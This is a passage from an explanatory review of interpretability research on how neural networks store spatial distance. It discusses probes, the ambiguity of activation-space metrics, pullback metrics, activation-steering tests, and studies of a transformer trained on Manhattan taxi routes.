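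These tests can't detect compressed depth, because a model that stored every room at half its true depth could pass all three perfectly. Halving depth is a linear map, so it preserves opposites and sums. It also keeps the three axes at right angles, because the compression runs along one of them.

The attempts to change the model's answers succeeded in 446 of 600 cases, which is good evidence that the model uses at least some of these directions. The results were worst for depth. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to isolate because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse. The model may not treat "behind" as the reverse of "in front of", which would fit their nearly perpendicular raw directions. However, "above" and "below" are also far from opposite in the raw activations, and both worked every time.

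### A map that shrinks as the walk goes on

The clearest case of a regular distortion in a stored map comes from a much simpler system. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers that predict the next move of a random walker on a square grid. The walker takes 20 steps and must finish at a set endpoint, or at one of two. One version adds obstacles. The transformers receive up to eight moves.

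After the first attention step, which combines information from all the moves so far, the activations contain three quantities:

x/t, y/t and log t

where x and y give the walker's position relative to the start, and t is the number of steps taken. The stored position is therefore the true position divided by the elapsed time. A walker four squares to the right after four steps has a stored x of 1, but the same square after eight steps has a stored x of 0.5. At any one moment the map has the right shape, and between moments its scale changes.

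This distortion follows from how the network computes position. The attention step averages all earlier moves with about equal weight. Left and right moves contribute opposite vectors, as do up and down moves, so the average is the total displacement divided by the number of moves.

Whether a probe reveals this distortion depends on its target. Probes for the three quantities above succeed, but no linear probe can multiply x/t by t to get x. For free random walks of one to eight steps, with each length equally common, the best linear prediction of x from these quantities has an R² of only about 0.65. From that score alone, a researcher might conclude that the network stores position imprecisely.

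The researchers also fitted the reverse map, from the three quantities to the activations, as Kutluozen and colleagues did for positions. The fit had an R² between 0.86 and 0.99, so the activations at this stage contain little else. Their geometry was nearly the same for different versions of the walk, with a CKA of 0.95 to 0.97 between the well-trained networks. Later layers reshaped the geometry to suit each version's next move, and the similarity dropped sharply.

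Recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time and update a running state, predicted the next move equally well. Probes could recover the same quantities from them, but the quantities were mixed with other information, and the networks had no separate stage for the map. So here too, networks can predict equally well but store different geometry, and the architecture helps to shape that geometry.

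### Activation space has no given ruler

The main objection to all this work is that distances between activations may not mean anything. A metre is the same length in every direction, but one unit in one direction of activation space need not be comparable to one unit in another.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the objection precisely in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. We can sometimes change a network's weights so that its activations change but its outputs stay the same for every input. They argue that any quantity that differs between the two versions is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the network computes.

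Attention provides an example. A transformer computes how much one token draws on another from the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. With a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1), the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5. If we multiply the first number of every query by 10 and divide the first number of every key by 10, the vectors become (10, 2) and (0.3, 1), and the dot product is still 3 + 2 = 5. The network behaves as before, but the distances and angles among its keys have changed. More generally, a matching change to the keys can undo any invertible linear change to the queries.

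The output layer of a language model has the same freedom. It scores each possible next word by the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an invertible change to one set of vectors, with the matching change to the other, leaves every probability the same.

The objection affects some measurements more than others. According to Yao and colleagues, the dimension of a set of activations stays the same under any affine change. Rotation and uniform rescaling don't change cosines, linear CKA or nearest-neighbour comparisons, but an uneven stretch can. Raw distances change even under uniform rescaling. Where a researcher reads the activations also matters. Park, Tehenan and colleagues and the grid-walker researchers measured the running activation to which each layer adds its correction, and rescaling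 queries and keys doesn't affect it. The argument about rescaling queries and keys therefore doesn't undermine their results, although this doesn't establish that the usual measure of distance is the right one.

One reply is that training produces one specific set of weights, and the resulting geometry is a fact about that particular network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs. Park's single-task models fail that requirement, and the multi-task models come closer to meeting it.

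Another reply is to choose a metric for a stated reason. Kiho Park and colleagues, for instance, chose one that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Yao and colleagues point out that this choice is disputable, because nearly perpendicular directions can arise in high-dimensional spaces without any learned structure.

The viewpoint test avoids the problem when a researcher applies it to distances that a model outputs in metres, but not when they apply it to distances between activations. If the activations were stretched unevenly and the next layer cancelled the stretch, the distance between the activations for a stick's two ends would change as the stick turned, even though the model still output the correct length.

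### Borrowing a ruler from the output

A more general answer is to measure a step in the activations by how much it changes the output. This is the pullback metric, which uses distances in the output space to define distances in the internal one. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf, 2021) explains it for generative models, in which a decoder f turns a short internal vector z, the latent vector, into an output such as an image.

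Let J be the matrix of the decoder's slopes at z, which says how fast each output number changes with each latent number. A small step δ in the latent space changes the output by Jδ, so the squared length of the step, measured in the output, is

|Jδ|² = δᵀJᵀJδ

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, and it can vary from point to point. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them.

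Suppose that a robot stores halved depths and a later layer doubles them. The output for a stored position (x, y) is (x, 2y), so

JᵀJ = (1 0; 0 4)

with the rows separated by a semicolon. One unit of stored depth then counts as √4 = 2 m, and one unit sideways as 1 m. The stored rectangle measures 2 m by 2 m under this ruler, even though ordinary distances between the activations make it 2 by 1. A bent scale straightens out in the same way. If a network stores depth as z^0.543 and its output stage reverses the bend, the path from the stored value for 1 m to the stored value for 10 m has a length of 9 m.

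The pullback metric thus describes the geometry the model uses in terms of the positions it stores. Any error in the output carries over to the metric. If the later layer didn't double the depths, the same calculation would give the rectangle a depth of 1 m, and nothing in the formula would show that this was wrong.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that this ruler also deals with arbitrary coordinates. Two models can learn exactly the same distribution of data with very different latent spaces. Let f_a and f_b be their decoders. The map from the first latent space to the second is

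A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

which finds the point in the second space with the same output as z. It follows that f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z). A path in the first latent space and its image in the second therefore decode to the same path in the output space, and a path has only one length there. Shortest-path distances, angles and volumes must agree between the two models as well. In the language of statistics, they are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them.

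The proof applies only if the two models' distributions are identical, and it makes several assumptions about the decoder:

- It is smooth, and the latent space is closed and bounded.
- No two latent points give the same output.
- Every small latent step changes the output.
- All the decoders under consideration can produce the same set of outputs.

Syrota and colleagues show that straight-line distances between latent points are identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a surface with no intrinsic curvature, like a sheet of paper that may be rolled but not stretched.

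To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They ran the test once on handwritten digits, with a decoder that satisfied the assumptions, and once on photographs of faces, with a decoder that might have given the same output for two latent points. In both cases, the shortest-path distances varied less between models than the straight-line distances did. Shortest-path distances take more computation, because each one requires a search for the shortest path.

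The assumptions are harder to satisfy for spatial world-models. Suppose a decoder turns a description of a scene into a photograph. A pinhole camera produces the same picture of a kitchen and of its exact miniature, so enlarging the whole scene around the camera changes the description but not the output. Two latent points then have the same output, and a small step in scale has zero length when distance is measured by changes in the photograph. Those distances would also be in units of pixel brightness instead of metres, and Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of output metric directly affects them.

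A network that outputs positions in metres solves the problem of units, but each of its layers may have hundreds of dimensions while the output has three. Most small changes to the activation could then leave the output unchanged. This breaks the assumption that every step changes the output, and Syrota and colleagues limit their proof to latent spaces with no more dimensions than the data. A researcher can still compute JᵀJ for a layer with more dimensions than the output and find which directions affect the reported position. But the calculation holds only for small steps, so it may not predict the effect of a change large enough to move a cup by a metre.

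## Testing which distances a model uses by changing its activations

Later layers may rescale a stored distance or ignore it. A researcher can test whether and how the model uses the distance by changing it in the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

### Adding a metre to a stored depth

Suppose that a probe reads depth from a network's activations as d̂ = w · a + b. A researcher shows the network a cup, pauses the computation at the probed layer, and adds a change δ that raises the probe's reading by exactly 1 m:

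w · δ = 1

The later layers then run as usual. If the reported distance also rises by 1 m, a metre on the probe's scale corresponds to a metre in the output. If it rises by 0.5 m, the probe's metre corresponds to only half a metre in the output. If it doesn't change, the output probably doesn't depend on what the researcher edited. Repeating the test with edits of several sizes, and with cups at several depths, shows whether the response is proportional.

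The toy systems P, Q and R all gave a perfect probe score, but they respond differently to this test.

| System | Stored depth | Edit that the probe equates with 1 m | Change in report | Change in report for one unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Half the true depth | 0.5 | 1 m | 2 m |
| Q | Half the true depth | 0.5 | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| R | True depth | 1 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |

The 1 m edit separates P, which reports true distances, from Q and R. Comparing the reports with the true depths would do this too, but the edit also shows that the reports depend on this activation. The edit can't separate Q from R, because the probe's weight already accounts for the different sizes of their stored depths.

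The last column separates Q and R, but activations have no fixed units, so the comparison needs a second direction as a reference. Suppose that Q and R also store sideways position in metres and report it correctly. Changing the activations by one unit sideways then changes the reported position by 1 m in both systems, whereas changing them by one unit of depth changes the reported depth by 1 m in Q and 0.5 m in R. So Q compresses depth before the edited layer and R after it.

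In a real network, many edits can raise the probe's reading by 1 m but affect the model's output differently. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is the depth plus some unrelated quantity and the second is the unrelated quantity alone. The probe subtracts the second from the first. The smallest edit that raises its reading by 1 m adds 0.5 to the first number and subtracts 0.5 from the second. But moving a cup 1 m farther away adds 1 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. If later layers use only the first number, the smallest edit raises the model's reported depth by only 0.5 m, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model halves distances.

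Noise causes the opposite error. If a network stores true depth with enough noise to give a probe an R² of 0.75, least squares gives the probe a weight of 0.75. Raising the probe's reading by 1 m then requires raising the stored depth by 1.33 m, so a network that reports its stored depth unchanged would report 1.33 m more.

Researchers can largely avoid both problems by building the edit from average activations instead of the probe's weights. For example, they can subtract the average activation for cups at 4 m from the average for cups at 5 m. Adding the difference to an activation changes it as a real extra metre of distance would.

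Even that difference may hold only near 4 m. In the network that stores depth as z^0.543, the linear probe fitted earlier equates 1 m with 0.27 units at every depth. If the output stage inverts this function, so that the model reports every depth correctly, adding 0.27 units moves an object at 1 m by 0.56 m and an object at 9 m by 1.42 m. The model would therefore seem to compress depth if a researcher tested only near objects, and to stretch it if they tested only far ones.

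### Edits that follow a curve

An edit can also create an activation that no real input would produce, and the later layers may then respond unpredictably. The risk is greater when the stored positions lie along a curve. In Karkada and colleagues' theory of place names, three places 10° apart on a straight line form a sharp bend in the activations. An edited activation halfway between the outer two is 0.69 units from the stored position of the middle place, slightly more than the stored distance between places 5° apart (0.67).

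*Curveball Steering* (2026) measured this effect with artificial activations on the surface of a sphere. Stronger straight-line edits pushed the points further from the surface, and curved edits did better when the surface was more sharply curved.

Damage from an edit may not show in the quantity the researcher wants to change. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) edits a language model's activations to shift the mean of its predicted bell-shaped distribution from 300 to 500. Moving the activations along a straight line can bring the mean to 500, but it makes the distribution much too wide. Moving them along the curve of natural activations preserves the distribution's shape.

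*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved edits on a wider range of tasks. In one, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged the activations for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activation along it in 50 steps. The model's answer passed through the days in order, whereas moving the activation along a straight line often made the answer jump between non-adjacent days.

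By their measure, outputs along the straight paths were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those along the curved paths. But the straight edits also replaced the whole activation, while the curved ones changed only its 64 main components and kept the rest of what the prompt had produced. Some of the straight edits' disadvantage could therefore come from erasing that remainder rather than from the shape of the path.

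Two of the tasks were spatial. In one, a language model read a long random walk over a 5 × 5 grid whose squares were named with unrelated words. Curved edits to the model's activations could move the predicted position along a row or column while barely affecting the other coordinate.

In the other, a small video network predicted the next frame of a game in which a car drives up a hill. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the car's stored position from −0.4 to 0.4 on the game's scale. In the decoded frames, curved edits moved the car smoothly up the hill, while straight edits made it blur and then jump to the end.

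This is close to a graded test of distance, but the researchers show the frames as examples and don't report how far the car moved for each step of the edit. They report that distances along the curve of activations correlated at 0.99 with distances in "behaviour". But for the car, they computed behaviour by comparing activations with the average activation for each position, so much of the agreement is built into the measure. In the language tasks, distance in behaviour is the difference between two sets of answer probabilities, not a number of days or grid squares.

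Fitting a curve shares a problem with training a probe, because both use the true positions as labels. Wurgaft and colleagues labelled points on the car's curve with its true positions, so the halfway point of an edit is roughly the average activation for the true halfway position, however unevenly the network spaces its positions. Distortion in the stored geometry therefore does not affect the edit, and only the car's measured movement could show whether the output was distorted.

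### Second copies and coarse answers

If a 1 m edit changes a model's report by only 0.5 m, the model may still store distances correctly. Suppose a network stores the correct depth in two places and reports the average. Raising one copy from 4 m to 5 m raises the report from 4 m to 4.5 m, the same 0.5 m change as in a network that halves depth. Moving the real cup 1 m farther away distinguishes the two cases, because the report changes by 1 m in the network with two copies and by 0.5 m in the one that halves depth. Editing both copies at once also changes the first network's report by 1 m.

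A model can store spatial information about objects outside the activations for the objects themselves. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with pictures of coloured squares. The researchers copied activations from a picture with the squares in the opposite order to see whether the model's answer about their order would switch. Copying the activations for the squares alone did not reliably change the answer, but it switched when they also copied the activations for the strips of background around the squares. From the first test alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model did not use the order it had stored.

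The output may also be too coarse to show a small change. Bhat and Yamasaki, whose models tended to repeat a few distances, compared pairs of views for which a model's answers were within 0.1 m of each other. The activations often differed considerably between the two views in Qwen2-VL-7B but hardly differed in SpatialRGPT. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the activations changed without affecting the answer, or that they never changed. A researcher can partly get around coarse answers by averaging all possible distances, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking only the most likely one.

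Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, show that the response to a graded edit can be uneven. They looked in Llama 2 for directions that predict the numbers the model gives for properties such as birth year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude, then edited the activations for new people and places along these directions in 80 steps. They applied the edits over a window rather than at a single point because later parts of a network can undo a local change.

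The table shows some of the answers for the philosopher Karl Popper and the German town of Zittau. An edit of strength 1 reaches the edge of the range seen in training.

| Edit strength | Popper's year of birth | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 12,000 |

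The answers mostly move in the right direction, but in jumps. Between edit strengths of −0.4 and −0.7, the answer for Popper's year of birth falls to 1619 before rising again. Heinzerling and Inui measured success by the rank correlation between edit strength and answer, which was 0.91 for Popper and 0.98 for Zittau. Zittau scored higher even though its edit gives the small town nearly the population of the world. A rank correlation shows that a direction affects the answer, but not how much the answer changes with each step along it. They judged the edits to latitude and longitude the same way, so those results don't show how many degrees a step corresponds to either.

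### Depth edits in an image generator

Stable Diffusion produces pictures, a finer-grained output than words, by removing noise over several steps. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read a depth for every pixel from the model's activations. They then shifted the depth map for each of 371 pictures by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction and adjusted the activations until the probes output the shifted map. They adjusted the activations only during the first three of 15 steps, starting from the same noise and text as for the original picture.

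The depths in the new pictures moved towards the shifted maps, with a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. Stable Diffusion therefore uses the depth information that the probe reads, or something closely tied to it. But the experiment mainly moved shapes around the picture, and didn't test whether a given change in stored depth produced an equal change in an object's depth.

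Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test in a smaller experiment. They added a second copy of an object to Stable Diffusion's stored depth map and moved it back step by step, and the copy looked further away in the resulting pictures. They judged this by eye, and only in a few examples because they had to edit each map by hand. They also shrank the copy in the map as they moved it back, to match perspective. Its smaller size in the pictures is therefore not independent evidence that Stable Diffusion responded to depth.

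Neither experiment could have measured depth in metres, because the depths came from MiDaS and had no fixed scale. MiDaS supplied both the probe's training targets and the depths of the finished pictures, so any distortion it applied equally to both would not have shown up in the error.

Other depth edits deal only with order. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that can encode which of two objects is nearer and still answer from a misleading cue such as size. Its edit pushes the two objects' activations apart along a depth direction, which strengthens the order the model already encodes. This can test whether depth order influences the answer, but not whether the model treats an encoded metre as a metre when it answers. Tehenan and colleagues' edits to direction words have the same limitation.

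### Place edits in language models

*More than Correlation* reports some of the first attempts to change where a language model represents places as being, using DeBERTa and GPT-Neo models with under 2 billion parameters each. The researchers used a probe for latitude and longitude to adjust the activation for a city's name, moving the decoded position closer to the true one or farther from it. They then used a separate classifier, trained on the final layer, to predict the city's country.

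For GPT-Neo, moving the position closer to the true one raised the classifier's accuracy, moving it farther away lowered the accuracy, and random changes had no effect. When the researchers moved Tokyo to the position of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the top answer did not change.

They also tested which word GPT-Neo predicted after a city's name and the phrase "is located in the country of". Correcting the position raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while pushing it away reduced accuracy almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the correction helped so little because GPT-Neo was already near its limit. The steep fall is weak evidence that GPT-Neo uses the position, because they pushed for 80 steps without keeping the activation within its natural range. This could have lowered accuracy by damaging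 other information in the activation.

In the one comparison that does involve distance, edits to DeBERTa based on a probe trained to minimise distance over the Earth's surface raised the classifier's accuracy by 2.5 points more than edits based on errors in degrees. The researchers count this as further evidence that the models encode the Earth's geometry, but a better probe could also explain the gain. A country is also a very coarse output, so GPT-Neo could halve every distance within France and still place each town in the right country.

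### A transformer trained on taxi routes

Researchers have learned much more from edits about the map inside a model trained on routes through Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues built training sequences from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence named an origin and a destination, then listed the turns between them, such as "N" or "SW". They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

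All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues argued that legal turns are too easy a test, because many intersections allow the same ones. They gave the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where a program that dropped its discs at random would almost always make a legal move without knowing anything about the board.

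They proposed a harder test: if two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk model passed in about half of cases, and the other two models passed in 10% or fewer.

Vafa and colleagues then used the random-walk model to generate routes between 6,400 pairs of places and drew the streets those routes required. The result looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others needed flyovers. Adding random errors to genuine routes at the model's error rate produced a much better map, so occasional slips couldn't explain the result. Frequent detours also made many of the model's routes invalid. When each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, only 51% of its routes remained valid.

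*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a much better map in the activations of the same random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. They could identify the taxi's location on new rides 99.7% of the time by finding the closest average.

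To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers subtracted the vector for the taxi's intersection from the activation and added the vector for another intersection. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but each required a different move. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections instead.

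This worked best with both vectors scaled to 1.5 times their natural size. At natural size, the success rate was 76.5%. Scaling the vectors is harmless in a test of which intersection the model acts on, but in a graded test it would turn an intended move of 1 m into one of 1.5 m. The success rate also depended on the direction of the edits. Edits along the directions of a trained probe succeeded in at most 59% of trials, although the probe identified intersections with 98% accuracy.

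Another test showed that the model encodes the streets between intersections. The researchers added an intersection's vector, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most afterwards. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, it was the vector of the intersection that the move leads to. That intersection was among the top five for 93.3% of streets.

The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular pattern in its activations that encodes the direction to the destination. They set this compass to 16 bearings and let the taxi drive for up to 12 moves. The median difference between the chosen bearing and the direction travelled was 18°. When they removed the compass, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

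### Why a good map produced bad routes

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model usually fails because it loses track of its location on the map. Most of the variation in its 4,516 intersection vectors lies in 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and activity for the correct intersection partly activates others. Normally the signal for the correct intersection is strong enough that this doesn't matter.

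Vafa and colleagues' reconstruction test used much longer trips than the training data, with origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart instead of 9. When a taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, the signal for its position became much weaker. The noise from other positions also grew as the ride went on. The model could then act as if the taxi were at another intersection and make an illegal move. States this late in a ride and this far from the destination made up 5.4% of all states in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the test, but accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

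Editing the model's activations supports this explanation. Weakening the position signal and adding noise made the model produce illegal moves from states where it had located itself correctly. Clearing the noise just before an illegal move cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Adding the correct intersection's vector after every move raised the share of rides with only legal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%. It also raised success with detours from 63% to 72% and the score on the test of equivalent routes from 0.52 to 0.69. The last two gains are modest, so strengthening the signal this way fixes only part of the problem.

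Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the random-walk model's routes don't fit a coherent street map, but a bad stored map wasn't the main reason. The other two models can't be defended in the same way, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. The earlier linear probes had located the taxi in both with over 90% accuracy, so conclusions about these two models depend heavily on the method used to read the taxi's position.

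### What the taxi model leaves open about distance

A model can represent which streets meet without representing how long they are. Enlarging Manhattan evenly would not change any random walk in the training data, so those walks give no information about the length of a block in metres.

A linear probe can recover latitude and longitude from the intersection vectors with an R² of 0.988 on held-out intersections. In an untrained model, the scores were 0.53 and 0.47. If the intersections were spread evenly along the island's roughly 20 km south-north length, the trained model's typical error in latitude would be about 600 m. As always, the scale comes from fitting the probe to the true coordinates. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the model uses these coordinates.

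Their compass test comes closer to a graded metric test than the other experiments here, because it compares the size of an edit with a measured effect on a real map. But it measures angles, and not very precisely. If a model's map halved all north–south distances, a destination truly north-east would appear at 63° from north instead of 45°, and this 18° shift is no larger than the compass's typical error. Signed errors at each bearing could still reveal such a regular distortion, but the published medians omit the direction of the error.

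The compass could also provide a better test. Suppose the destination is 1 km due east of the taxi. Moving the taxi's stored position 1 km south should turn the compass to the north-east, 45° from north. If the model halved north–south distances, the compass would turn only to 63° from north. Repeating this with larger and smaller moves would show the relative distances the model uses, but not their overall scale. Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi's stored position and steered its compass separately, but they didn't report how one changes the other.

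One result suggests that the model responds to something like distance. When the researchers replaced a nearby destination with a far one and kept the rest of the ride the same, the signal for the taxi's position weakened in 86.5% of cases. But they measured distance in moves, and changing the destination also changed how likely the earlier route was, so they can't say that distance caused the effect.

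The question can't be answered from distances between the intersection vectors either, because the vectors group mainly by legal moves. For 61% of intersections, the closest vector belongs to another intersection with exactly the same legal moves. When Beckmann and colleagues clustered the vectors, the clusters matched legal moves much better than neighbourhoods (0.57 against 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match). Map distance has a weaker effect. Among intersections with the same legal moves, the pairs closest on the map had vectors with an average cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the pairs farthest apart.

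The model groups intersections this way because it is trained to predict the next turn, and two intersections with the same exits call for similar predictions even if they are at opposite ends of Manhattan. A smaller model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training encoded legal moves before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. The grouping probably persists because it makes mistakes less harmful. If the model confuses two intersections with the same exits, its next turn is still legal, and the positions it stored on earlier moves can help it recover its location. Confusing two neighbouring corners with different one-way streets could lead to an illegal turn, so their vectors can be far apart even though the corners are a block from each other.
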